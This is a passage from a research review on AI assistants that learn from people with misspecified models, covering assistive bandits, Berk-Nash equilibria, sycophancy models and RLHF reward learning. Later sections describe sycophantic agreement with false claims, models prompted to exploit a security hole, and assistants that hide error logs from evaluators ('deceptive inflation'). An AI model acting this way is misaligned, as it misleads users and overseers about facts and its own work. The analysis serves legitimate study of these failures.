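If H wants a new shape each game, with the same odds, the literal H keeps losing 0.8 a game with the pragmatic robot. She can stop this by learning to start on top when she wants the tall shape, which she can do without losing anything. It seems reasonable to expect this of someone who works with the same robot every day, but not of a first-time user.

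### People who are still learning what they like

So far H has known her own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an H who has to discover them. She faces several slot-machine arms, each with an unknown probability of paying out. In each round she asks for an arm, and R pulls that arm or a different one. She sees which arm R pulled and whether it paid out, but R never sees the payout.

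If R assumes that H already knows which arm is best, they can get stuck on the worse one. Suppose there are two arms. H knows that one pays half the time, but she has never tried the other, which pays 70% of the time. She asks for the untried arm first, and there is a 30% chance that it doesn't pay. If it doesn't, and she always asks for the arm with the best record so far, she switches to the familiar arm and stays with it. R treats her first request as a mistake and pulls the arm she has asked for most often, or the latest one if there is a tie. Neither of them tries the better arm again, so they lose an average of 0.2 a round from then on.

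Chan and colleagues proved that an R that accounts for her learning can avoid this. It pulls each arm occasionally on her behalf, less often over time, and otherwise pulls the one she has asked for most. The average loss then falls to zero if the arm she asks for most often always has the best record.

They also trained an assistant for each of six strategies that H might follow, then paired every assistant with every strategy. The strategies were:

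- greedy: ask for the arm with the best record, with a random choice 10% of the time;
- win-stay, lose-shift: repeat an arm that has just paid, and otherwise switch at random;
- Thompson sampling: choose each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given what she has seen;
- UCL: favour arms that might turn out to be good, with some noise;
- Gittins index: the optimal strategy for an endless game in which later rewards count for less;
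- informed: know the best arm from the start, but choose at random 10% of the time.

The table shows, to one decimal place, how much total reward H gained or lost over 50 rounds with four arms, compared with having no assistant.

| H's actual strategy | R assumes greedy | R assumes win-stay | R assumes Thompson | R assumes UCL | R assumes Gittins | R assumes informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
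| Greedy | 2.1 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −0.1 | −4.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| UCL | 1.8 | −1.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Gittins index | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Informed | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −3.1 | 1.5 |

When the assistant assumed the wrong strategy, its help made the person do worse in 16 of the 30 pairings. These losses are large for this game, in which the best unassisted strategy falls only 3.2 short of always pulling the best arm. Assuming that the person was informed when she was still learning hurt four of the five learners. The greedy learner benefited only when the assistant had the right model of her.

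Some wrong assumptions did no harm. The assistant trained for a greedy learner helped players using every strategy except the Gittins index. A player using Thompson sampling did slightly better with the assistant trained for win-stay, lose-shift than with the one trained for her own strategy, probably because training produced only approximately optimal assistants. That would also explain why the Gittins player lost reward with an assistant that had the right model of her.

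The biggest gain came from win-stay, lose-shift, which is a poor way to learn alone because it abandons a good arm after any pull that gives no reward. This hardly matters with the right assistant, because H's decision to stay or switch reveals whether the last pull gave a reward. R can therefore choose arms as if it had seen the rewards itself.

H could go further and use her requests purely as signals. Hadfield-Menell found that such codes can achieve optimal learning, but can do arbitrarily badly if R decodes them wrongly. Suppose she asks for the first arm whenever the last pull won and the second whenever it lost, and R has this backwards. R counts wins as losses and losses as wins, so it settles on the worse arm. If the arms win 90% and 10% of the time, she averages 0.8 fewer wins per round than the better arm would give her, and further signals make R more confident in its mistake.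 An R that takes requests at face value can't learn as fast from such an H, but it also can't mistake her wins for losses by misreading the code.

No people took part in these experiments, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies are simple stand-ins for how people learn. The table is good evidence that a wrong model of learning can do harm, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with real users.

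### Wrong beliefs, right actions

An assistant that watches someone learn may find out what to do for her without finding out how much she values the alternatives. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a predictor that watches a learner and cannot intervene. It assumes only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss per round tends to zero.

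The predictor can find good actions simply by always recommending whatever she did last. Each recommendation is then as good as her choice one round earlier, so the predictor's total loss exceeds hers by at most one round's loss. Her average loss goes to zero, so the predictor's does too.

Her reward values, however, can't always be inferred from her behavior. Suppose H eats at the same Thai restaurant every night. She might value it at 1 and the Italian place next door at 0, or value both at ½. Either way, she has no regret and behaves identically. Whatever the predictor guesses, in at least one of these cases its average error, measured as the distance between the true and estimated values, is at least 0.35 a night. In the worst case, then, its total error grows linearly with the number of nights.

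The predictor therefore has a persistent error in its beliefs, but not in its actions while the Thai restaurant is open. If the restaurant closes and R has to choose between Italian and Indian food, it has learned nothing that would help. The error comes from non-identifiability rather than a wrong model, and asking H a single question could reduce it.

A learner whose choices are noisier reveals more about her values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the predictor can recover H's values, up to a constant added to all of them, if she is Boltzmann-rational and her estimates of her own rewards become accurate over time. She still chooses worse restaurants now and then, and how often she chooses each one shows how much she likes it. But the predictor needs to know her β. If it assumes the wrong one, its error in beliefs again persists, this time because its model is wrong. It still ranks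 every restaurant correctly and misjudges only the scale of her preferences.

An assistant's estimates can stay wrong without making the person it serves worse off, at least until it has to weigh one thing against another, such as a better restaurant against a longer journey. Its beliefs and its actions therefore need separate checks.

### People who respond to help

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that an assistant that only makes suggestions can leave H worse off, even when the suggestions are correct and she is free to ignore them. In the paper's example, H can go left for a certain reward of 0.5, or go right and face a second choice, where going right again gives a reward of 1 and going left gives −1. Without suggestions, she takes the 0.5. If she reached the second choice, she would pick at random.

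The best plan is to go right twice, so R suggests that. If she accepts each suggestion with probability α, her expected reward is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

For any α between 0 and ½, this is less than the 0.5 she would have earned alone. With α = 0.25, it is about 0.44. R's advice sometimes gets her to the second choice, where she usually ignores it. If R's model of her included this, R would suggest going left.

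If R always assumes that she will follow its advice, she bears this loss every time. R can instead treat α as unknown and estimate it from how often she accepts its advice. In Dieckow and Murena's simulations, when acceptance was low, an R that did this performed as well as one given the user's true parameters. R did worst when it greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its advice. The simulations used a small grid world and no human participants.

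R may also affect H's choices by controlling what she sees. Emmons and colleagues proved that an R helping a Boltzmann-rational human can have a reason to interfere with her observations. Suppose that one hotel is better than another by 1 point in half of all weeks and by 9 points in the rest, and that β = 1. If H knows which kind of week it is, she picks the worse hotel 27% of the time when the gap is 1 and almost never when it is 9, so she loses about 0.13 points a week on average. If R hides which kind of week it is, she acts on the average gap of 5, hardly ever picks the worse hotel, and loses about 0.03 points a week.

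If she is noisy in this way, hiding the information helps her. But if her apparent mistakes reflect something R has no feature for, such as a friend who lives near the second hotel, R is hiding information that she was using well.

An assistant in a more complicated setting needs a model of everything H might do in response to it. To find out which model works best, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant with each of eight models of the player, then tested every assistant with all eight. Two of the models were programs trained to maximise reward, one of them with a method that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three more imitated recordings of five real players, and three combined imitation with planning. In each group of three, one model used recordings of people playing alone, one used recordings of people playing with a human assistant, and one used both.

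| Model of the player | Prediction error on people playing alone | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward, with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, alone | 2.11 | 30% |
| Imitation, with assistant | 2.13 | 40% |
| Imitation, both | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation and planning, alone | 2.18 | 66% |
| Imitation and planning, with assistant | 2.25 | 74% |
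| Imitation and planning, both | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to what people did. In the usual units, an error of 1.98 means the model assigned a typical action a probability of about 1 in 7. The approximately Boltzmann model assigned it a probability of about 1 in 200,000.

The assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with a model that combined imitation and planning did best. The pure imitation model predicted individual actions slightly better, but its small errors built up and it finished far less of the house than real players did. As with the grid-world teachers, the model that best predicted people's next move was not the most useful one for training an assistant.

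A mismatch was less damaging here than in the bandit experiments. In most pairings, the assistant reduced the player's work without reducing how much of the house got finished. But all the players in this comparison were models. Real people tried only one of the eight assistants, the one trained with imitation and planning on both sets of recordings, so nobody knows whether people would rank the eight in the same order.

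## When the assistant's own actions determine what it observes

In the order-following game, H gives an order every round, and R sees the order even if it then does something else. An assistant that makes the bookings itself gets less evidence. If H only tells it whether she liked the hotel it chose, it learns nothing new about the hotels it didn't choose.

Suppose she often visits a city with two hotels, and enjoys 80% of her stays at the quiet one and 60% at the central one. R books each hotel once, and she happens to enjoy the central one and dislike the quiet one. Even with the right kind of model, R can then get stuck on the central hotel, as the slot-machine player got stuck on the worse arm after one unlucky pull. R never books the quiet hotel again, so it gets no evidence that its estimate for that hotel is too low.

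Economists call a belief like this self-confirming. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) traces the idea to Battigalli in 1987 and, independently, Fudenberg and Levine in 1993. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given her beliefs, and the feedback from her own play can't show that those beliefs are wrong. As with the slot machines, the remedy is for R to book the neglected hotel now and then.

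### Berk-Nash equilibrium

If R's model leaves out the truth, the cure is less reliable. Berk's theorem gives the best-fit parameter for data that R doesn't influence. When R does influence the data, each of its actions produces its own evidence, so the best fit depends on how often R takes each one. Write π(a) for the share of rounds in which R takes action a, Q(·|a) for the real distribution of what R then observes, and Qθ(·|a) for the distribution that θ predicts. The misfit of θ is

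K(π, θ) = Σ π(a) × D(Q(·|a) ‖ Qθ(·|a)), summed over all actions a

and Θ*(π) is the set of parameters in Θ that make K(π, θ) as small as possible. An action that R never takes drops out of the sum, so a parameter can be wildly wrong about that action and still fit best.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, used this to define a resting point for learners with wrong models. For a single learner, π is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ over Θ such that:

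- every action with π(a) above zero maximises expected reward under μ;
- μ puts all its probability on Θ*(π).

A Nash equilibrium requires the learner's beliefs to be correct, while a self-confirming equilibrium requires only that they match the evidence it sees. A Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only that they fit that evidence as well as any model in Θ can, so a learner can stay in one while its observations keep contradicting its predictions.

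Esponda and Pouzo proved that their finite games always have at least one such equilibrium, and that if behaviour settles, it settles on one of these equilibria. But the only equilibrium may be one in which the learner chooses randomly among its actions, and then its behaviour may never settle.

### A monopolist who cannot settle on a price

The classic example comes from Nyarko's *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (1991). In Esponda and Pouzo's numerical version, a monopolist with no costs can charge 2 or 10. It sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price earns more, 68 against 20.

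The monopolist doesn't know this. It believes that sales equal a − b × price, plus noise, where a is between 33 and 40 and b is between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two real points has a = 42 and b = 4, which is outside those limits. What it learns depends on what it has been charging:

| Past prices | Best-fit a and b | Takings it expects at 2 | Takings it expects at 10 | Price it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
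| Always 2 | 40 and 3 | 68 | 100 | 10 |
| Always 10 | for example, 35 and 3.3 | 57 | 20 | 2 |
| 10 once in 36 rounds | 40 and 3.33 | 66.7 | 66.7 | Either |
| (The truth) | 42 and 4 | 68 | 20 | 2 |

After charging the low price for a long time, the monopolist expects a large profit from the high one. It tries the high price, sells almost nothing, and goes back to the low price. As low-price data build up again, it comes to expect the large profit again.

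The only Berk-Nash equilibrium is the mixture in the third row. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows that in some examples of this kind, the share of rounds given to each action converges even though the actions never do. That should happen here if the monopolist always charges the price that looks best at the moment. It prefers the high price whenever high prices make up less than 1/36 of its history, and the low price otherwise. It therefore makes the mistake of charging the high price about once every 36 rounds, losing 48 each time, or 1.33 a round on average. This average loss is only 2% of its takings, but it never shrinks.

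The seller can't detect the error from its average takings either, because in equilibrium it expects to take in 66.7 a round and on average it does. It could find the error only by comparing expected and actual sales at each price separately. At the high price, it expects to sell 6.7 units but sells 2.

Not every misspecified learner cycles. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved that beliefs and actions converge in a class of models where actions vary continuously and a single number sums up the learner's belief. Esponda and colleagues, though, found cases in which even the frequencies of the learner's actions never settle. A learner can also cycle because it is wrong about timing. *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags* (2020) describes an agent with this error that keeps switching actions, which prevents it from learning the true state even though that state is among its hypotheses.

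### Why trying everything may not be enough

The monopolist tries both prices forever, so its error doesn't come from a lack of exploration. Suppose it has to start by charging each price in 100 rounds. It then correctly prefers the low price. But if it charges the low price from then on, the 100 high-price rounds become a shrinking share of its history, and after round 3,600 the high price looks attractive again. A monopolist with the right model would learn enough from the first few sales at each price, but this one has to keep experimenting with the high price, and those experiments cost as much as the mistakes they prevent.

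How a learner chooses its experiments also affects what it concludes. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor sees a student's first performance and decides whether to praise or criticise it. The student's second performance is independent of both the first and the feedback. But the instructor doesn't know about regression to the mean, and thinks the second performance equals the first plus some effect of what she said. She mostly criticises poor performances, which tend to be followed by better ones, and mostly praises good performances, which tend to be followed by worse ones. She therefore concludes that criticism improves performance and praise worsens it.

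In the example, the penalty for insincere feedback grows with the size of the lie. If the penalty is twice that size, she ends up criticising everyone who scores less than 0.88 standard deviations above average. That is 81% of students, and 31% of all students are criticised for above-average work. She believes that criticism raises the next score by 0.33 and praise lowers it by 1.43, although neither has any effect. She never discovers this, even though she uses both all the time. If she chose between them by coin toss, she would learn that neither has an effect, but new evidence would start to mislead her again once she went back to using her judgement.

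An assistant that coaches someone, or decides when to remind her of things, could easily make the same mistake. If it sends reminders mainly after bad days, it will probably credit the reminders for the better days that follow.

A misspecified learner can also benefit from learning from its own actions. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces a progressive tax but thinks that every extra pound is taxed at the same rate. Her best-fit line has the right slope around the income she earns, so she works exactly as much as she should. If she instead assumes that her marginal rate equals her average rate, she works too much, because the average rate is lower in a progressive system.

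### How large the lasting loss can be

Research on misspecified bandits puts limits on the loss. In a bandit problem, a learner picks one action per round and sees only that action's reward. Like R, a linear bandit learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d features. Let ε be the largest difference between any action's true expected reward and the best such sum.

*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* collects the main earlier results (2025). Ignoring constants and logarithms, good algorithms keep total regret over T rounds below

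d√T + ε√d × T

Dividing by T gives an estimation error of d/√T, which vanishes as T grows, plus a constant ε√d. Bogunovic and Krause showed in 2021 that some loss of order ε per round is unavoidable in the setting they studied. Suppose an assistant describes hotels with 25 features, and even the best possible weights give predictions that are off by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. These formulas bound its lasting loss at about 0.1 per round, and no algorithm can guarantee a loss much below 0.02.

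*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that any algorithm with the best possible guarantee on truly linear problems must suffer linear regret on some problem where only one action departs from the linear model. The proof starts with a linear problem that has about √T actions. To meet its guarantee, the algorithm can choose inferior actions in only about √T rounds, so it hardly ever tries some of them. If one of these is actually the best, the algorithm misses it. It fails because it relies on the features instead of checking each action, which is also what makes it efficient.

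A small misfit may still do no harm in the long run. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) shows that total regret stops growing if the misfit is below roughly the gap in reward between the best action and the next best, divided by √d, where d is the number of features. With 25 features and a gap of 0.2, that threshold is about 0.04. Above it, regret can grow linearly for as long as there are more actions than rounds.

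After that, the learner can stop using the features and estimate each action separately, and its regret then grows only logarithmically. The lower bound in *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) likewise stops growing once the learner has had time to try every action. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) concludes that a learner with no idea how large ε might be is effectively in the same position as one without features.

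So exploration can fix this kind of misspecification only if the same actions keep coming up and R sees the reward. In the hidden-feature example, R faces new options in every round and receives only orders, so it cannot learn about each option separately.

### A model of sycophancy

Xu and colleagues apply this theory to language models. In their model of sycophancy, a user states a false belief and the AI either agrees with her or corrects her. The AI then receives a label, 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, and its objective is to receive as many 1s as possible. The label is 1 with probability p_S if the AI agrees and p_H if it corrects her.

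The AI could learn these two probabilities separately. Instead, Xu and colleagues assume that it has a single parameter θ, and believes that agreeing earns approval with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ. In other words, it can't conceive of users who approve of both, or of neither. If it agrees in a share π of its answers, the best fit is

θ* = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H)

and it prefers to agree when θ* is above ½. There are four main cases.

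| Approval probabilities | AI with the one-parameter model | AI with the right model |
|---|---|---|
| p_S above ½, p_H below ½ | Agrees | Agrees |
| p_H above ½, p_S below ½ | Corrects | Corrects |
| Both above ½ | Can settle on either | Picks whichever earns more |
| Both below ½ | Never settles | Picks whichever earns more |

If p_S = 0.8 and p_H = 0.9, an AI that always agrees has θ* = 0.8, so it expects a correction to earn approval only 20% of the time and keeps agreeing. It perfectly predicts the approval it receives, but it loses 0.1 a round. If it corrected users in 10% of its answers, those corrections would earn approval 90% of the time, but θ* would fall only to 0.73, so it would still prefer to agree. It would have to correct users in more than 43% of its answers before it came to prefer correcting them. With the right model, a modest number of corrections would be enough to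 cause that switch.

When p_S = 0.2 and p_H = 0.4, an AI that always agrees learns that agreeing fails and switches to correcting. An AI that always corrects learns that correcting fails and switches to agreeing. Xu and colleagues call this a two-step cycle without an equilibrium, but they count only equilibria in which the AI always does the same thing. There is also a mixed equilibrium, as in the monopolist's case. An AI that remembers everything would end up agreeing in about a quarter of its answers, losing 0.05 a round.

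To cover both kinds of outcome, they use an idea from *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025). A set of actions is self-justified if each action in it is the best choice under some belief that fits the evidence produced by actions in the set. Esponda and Pouzo proved that the largest such set, called the rationalizable actions, contains every action a learner takes infinitely often. In the sycophancy model, this set excludes agreeing only if p_H is above ½ and p_S is below ½. With the right model, p_H would only have to be higher than p_S.

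The threshold of ½ comes from the assumption that the two probabilities add up to 1. If the AI believed they added up to 1.6, the threshold would be 0.8. The particular thresholds are therefore less reliable than the general lesson that a learner can get stuck when it assumes two separate things are linked.

This is also a model of feedback, not of a person in the sense used so far. θ describes what earns approval, but not what the user values or whether her approval is a good guide to those values. Even with a perfect model of her approval, the AI would agree with her whenever that earned more approval, for instance because the people rating its answers failed to notice errors.

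### What happened with six language models

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the first experiment, the prompt instructed each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at the history to see what earned it. A user then made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between two actions, AGREE and CORRECT. Xu and colleagues tried a 10-by-10 grid of approval probabilities, with ten runs of 50 rounds at each point. The models' weights never changed, so the models learned only from their last ten rounds, which the prompt listed.

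The results match the table. When only corrections were likely to earn approval, all six models had a median agreement rate near zero in the last ten rounds. When only agreement was likely to earn approval, they almost always agreed. Runs varied widely when both were likely to earn approval, and the models switched between agreeing and correcting most often when neither was.

Xu and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their conclusions that an AI's prior beliefs determine whether it is safe and that they have definitively ruled out explanations in which its model is correct. A learner with the right model, which has a separate estimate for each action, produces the same four regions with the same boundaries at ½ if it starts both estimates at ½, remembers ten rounds, and always picks the action that looks better. If both actions usually earn approval, it sticks with whichever one first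 does well, because its estimate for the other is still ½. If both usually fail, it keeps switching between them and forgets each failure after ten rounds. If only one usually works, it settles on that one. This learner's only faults are a short memory and a failure to explore. The researchers didn't compare the AI models with such a learner or measure what those models believed.

The larger claim is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own theory, in which rewards matter a great deal. If p_H is 0.8, lowering p_S from 0.6 to 0.4 makes correcting the only lasting behaviour. The paper also extends the theory to hallucination by relabelling the two actions as a fluent falsehood and a less fluent truth, but the experiment tested only agreement.

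The second experiment concerned deception. A model could report a security hole for a guaranteed 10 points, or exploit it and gain 100 points if it wasn't caught but lose 100 if it was. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. The researchers varied that chance from 0 to 100% and gave the models one of three prompts. Models with the "overconfident" prompt exploited the hole nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught, while models with the "pessimistic" prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. Models with the "conflicted" prompt fell in between.

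The overconfident prompt told the model that the risk was below 10% and that it rarely updated this belief, "even after failures". The pessimistic prompt put the risk above 90%. The conflicted prompt told the model to estimate the risk from experience, but to keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. The experiment therefore shows that these models follow instructions about what to believe, but not that they learn from evidence within a restricted set of hypotheses. Xu and colleagues recommend building this kind of pessimism into AI systems, but it is also a persistent error. When there is no risk, it lowers the model's score by 90 points a round. The lower score is worth accepting in this game because the game awards points for deception.

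The first experiment would be more informative if, after a model had agreed with users for forty rounds, the researchers asked it to estimate how often a correction would earn approval. If it had the one-parameter model, its answer would be about 20% when agreement had earned approval 80% of the time, and about 40% when agreement had earned it 60% of the time. If it merely hadn't explored, its answer wouldn't depend on how often agreement had earned approval.

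## Reward models trained on human comparisons

The human judgements behind RLHF are mostly comparisons. An evaluator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the one she prefers, and the developer fits the reward model's scores to many such choices from many evaluators. When the developer then trains the language model on those scores, a penalty stops it from moving too far from its starting point, so it maximises

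average score − λ × D(new model ‖ original model)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Getting scores from choices takes a behavioural model, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the noisily rational model of a human with β = 1, applied to a choice between two options. If A is worth one point more than B, the model predicts that evaluators will prefer A 73% of the time, so a 73–27 split in the data becomes a one-point difference in the scores.

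The formula assumes that all evaluators share one reward function r, see everything that matters about an answer, and compare the total reward each answer brings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a 2023 result by Skalse and colleagues that, under these assumptions, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every course of action, up to a constant added to all of them. That is enough to work out the best policy.

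### One score for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. If each user picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points above B. But the average value across users is 0.6 for A and 4 for B, so a language model that gives everyone A provides 3.4 less value per answer than one that gives everyone B.

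More comparisons make the error more likely. B gets a majority by luck about one time in six after ten comparisons, about one time in sixty after 100, and practically never after 1,000.

A noise-free choice shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Noise would help here. If the evaluators were noisily rational with β = 1, the 60% would pick A only 73% of the time, because the difference is small to them, and the 40% would almost always pick B, so B would win 56% of comparisons. But if only 30% of users cared strongly about B, A would win 51% of comparisons even with the noise, although B would be worth 3 on average and A only 0.7.

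*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. In its example, a chatbot advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but harms poorer ones a great deal. An evaluator's mood or the instructions she follows can also be hidden context.

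They also prove what the reward model learns in such cases. Suppose that evaluators compare every pair of answers equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model can represent any set of scores. It then ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

Borda count of A = average probability that A wins a comparison with another answer

Each person contributes an answer's percentile rank among all the answers, not its value to her, so the 40% who value B at 10 have no more influence than if they valued it at 1.

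The ranking of A and B can also depend on which other answers are in the data, even if nobody changes her mind about A or B. If everyone ranks a third answer, C, just below B, then A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its count is 0.7, and the reward model ranks B first. If everyone ranks C just below A instead, A's count is 0.8 and B's is 0.4. Evaluators may even have a reason to lie, since misreporting their preferences can shift the Borda count in their favor.

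Some disagreement is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers correctly by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, provided the distribution's shape meets a mild condition. Ordinary lapses of attention may come close to meeting these requirements, but opinions of A and B do not, because people differ far more about B.

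In general, no method that relies only on such comparisons can be sure of finding the answer with the higher average utility. If the 40% valued B at 1 instead of 10, every comparison would come out the same way, but A would be the better answer, with an average utility of 0.6 to B's 0.4. The single-score reward model ranks A higher in both cases. A model that allowed for groups with different strengths of feeling would leave open which answer is better, which would at least give the developer a reason to collect other evidence.

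Average utility may be the wrong goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count offers some protection against that. It is also hard to say how one person's 10 compares with another person's 1. These objections are weaker when the hidden context varies within one person, such as whether she is in a hurry today, because weighing her own gains against her own losses is less controversial.

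To see how much this matters in real data, researchers used a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, evaluators chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The reward model's input does not include which criterion the evaluators used. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on pairs of one safe and one harmful answer to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

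| Comparisons used for training | Share of tests in which the reward model prefers the harmful answer | Agreement with evaluators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A reward model trained on both halves together preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of the tests. The figures date from 2023 and describe reward models, not chatbots trained on them. In this case the developer could have given the reward model the instruction each evaluator was following, but that is only possible when someone has recorded it.

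### When evaluators see only part of the work

An assistant that uses software tools does much of its work where its evaluator can't see it. Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who sees only a log, infers what happened, and compares the rewards she expects given that belief. Her choices are otherwise noisily rational. Standard training treats her as if she had seen everything. If the same events always produce the same log, then with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns how good the work looks to her, and the assistant maximises that.

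In their main example, an assistant earns a reward of 1 for installing graphics drivers and can then try to install a package called CUDA for another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5. In the version used here, a failure the assistant hides by suppressing error messages subtracts 6. If the log shows that the drivers were installed but contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant stopped after the drivers or hid a failure.

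The table gives each policy's average reward, both actual and as it appears to her. In the easy case, the installation succeeds half the time, and she thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. In the hard case, the installation succeeds 10% of the time, and she puts that chance at 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | Easy case: real reward | Easy case: how it looks | Hard case: real reward | Hard case: how it looks |
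|---|---|---|---|---|
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the easy case, training selects the policy that hides errors. When CUDA fails, the real total is −5, but the evaluator sees a log with no errors and values it at −2, halfway between the 1 for stopping and the −5 for a hidden failure. The assistant looks better to the evaluator than an honest one but earns 0.5 less reward. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

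In the hard case, the assistant ought to stop, but a suspicious evaluator rates a silent log very poorly. Training therefore favors an attempt that will probably fail with visible errors, which earns 3.5 less reward than stopping. This is called overjustification, because the assistant gives up real reward to avoid looking worse than it is. Making the evaluator more suspicious is therefore not a general remedy. Suspicion above 5/6 would make the assistant log its errors in the easy case, but in the hard case it causes a larger loss than the deception did.

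Lang and colleagues consider the case where logs depend only on what happened. They prove that if training favours a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of these two faults when compared with a truly optimal policy that training would reject. The assistant need not intend to mislead anyone, since it only has to maximise the score.

They also tested a correction that assumes the developer knows exactly how the evaluator forms her beliefs. Across four simulated cases, uncorrected training always led to a suboptimal action, while corrected training led to the best action in three. In the fourth, the easy case above, the assistant still hid errors after the correction. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so even with the misspecification fixed, comparisons cannot identify how much the evaluator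 values one kind of success over the other. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted the same ambiguity there.

These tests used simulated evaluators. For evidence from language models, Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, which found that deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators saw only part of the work or had limited time.

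The learner can also be the one that lacks information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that has to infer a hidden state, such as a user's goals, from text or clicks. The paper's bound on the error in the learned reward includes a part that vanishes as comparisons accumulate and a part that depends on how well the learner models the hidden state. More comparisons do not reduce the second part. More recorded interactions can, but only under the paper's assumptions that the learner's set of candidate models contains the true one and that the influence of past states fades quickly.

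### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Even an evaluator who sees everything may not compare total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two short clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car heads for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −1 for a scrape and −100 for a crash. The rewards within the clips add up to 0 and −1, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time.

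Knox and colleagues think people will prefer the second, because its driver did as well as possible. They propose that people compare regret, which for a clip without chance events is

regret = best total available at the start − (reward during the clip + best total available at the end)

The first clip has a regret of 100, because the car started out safe and now cannot avoid the crash. The second has a regret of 0. Negative regret replaces reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, so evaluators should almost always choose the second clip.

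The researchers collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 online workers who watched clips of a delivery van on a grid. The regret model predicted held-out choices better than the total-reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, but neither predicted people well. A coin toss would have a loss of 0.69. The regret model gave a typical choice a probability of about 57%, and the total-reward model gave it about 54%.

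Both models led to near-optimal policies when the training set was large, but the regret model did so more often when it was small. If people compare regret and the developer treats their choices as comparisons of reward, the reward model learns each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action in a situation and negative for the rest. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this confusion. An assistant that maximises the advantage still picks the best action, which plausibly explains why both models did well with enough data. But how far an action falls short of the best one depends on what can happen next, so the learned scores could mislead an assistant where the same actions have different consequences.

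The standard model's good result also depended on a second batch of comparisons, which Knox and colleagues collected solely to improve its performance. Without that batch, the model did worse than acting at random. Comparisons of total reward between clips of equal length also cannot distinguish a reward of -1 per step from a reward of +1 per step, and an assistant that acts on the second will avoid finishing the task.

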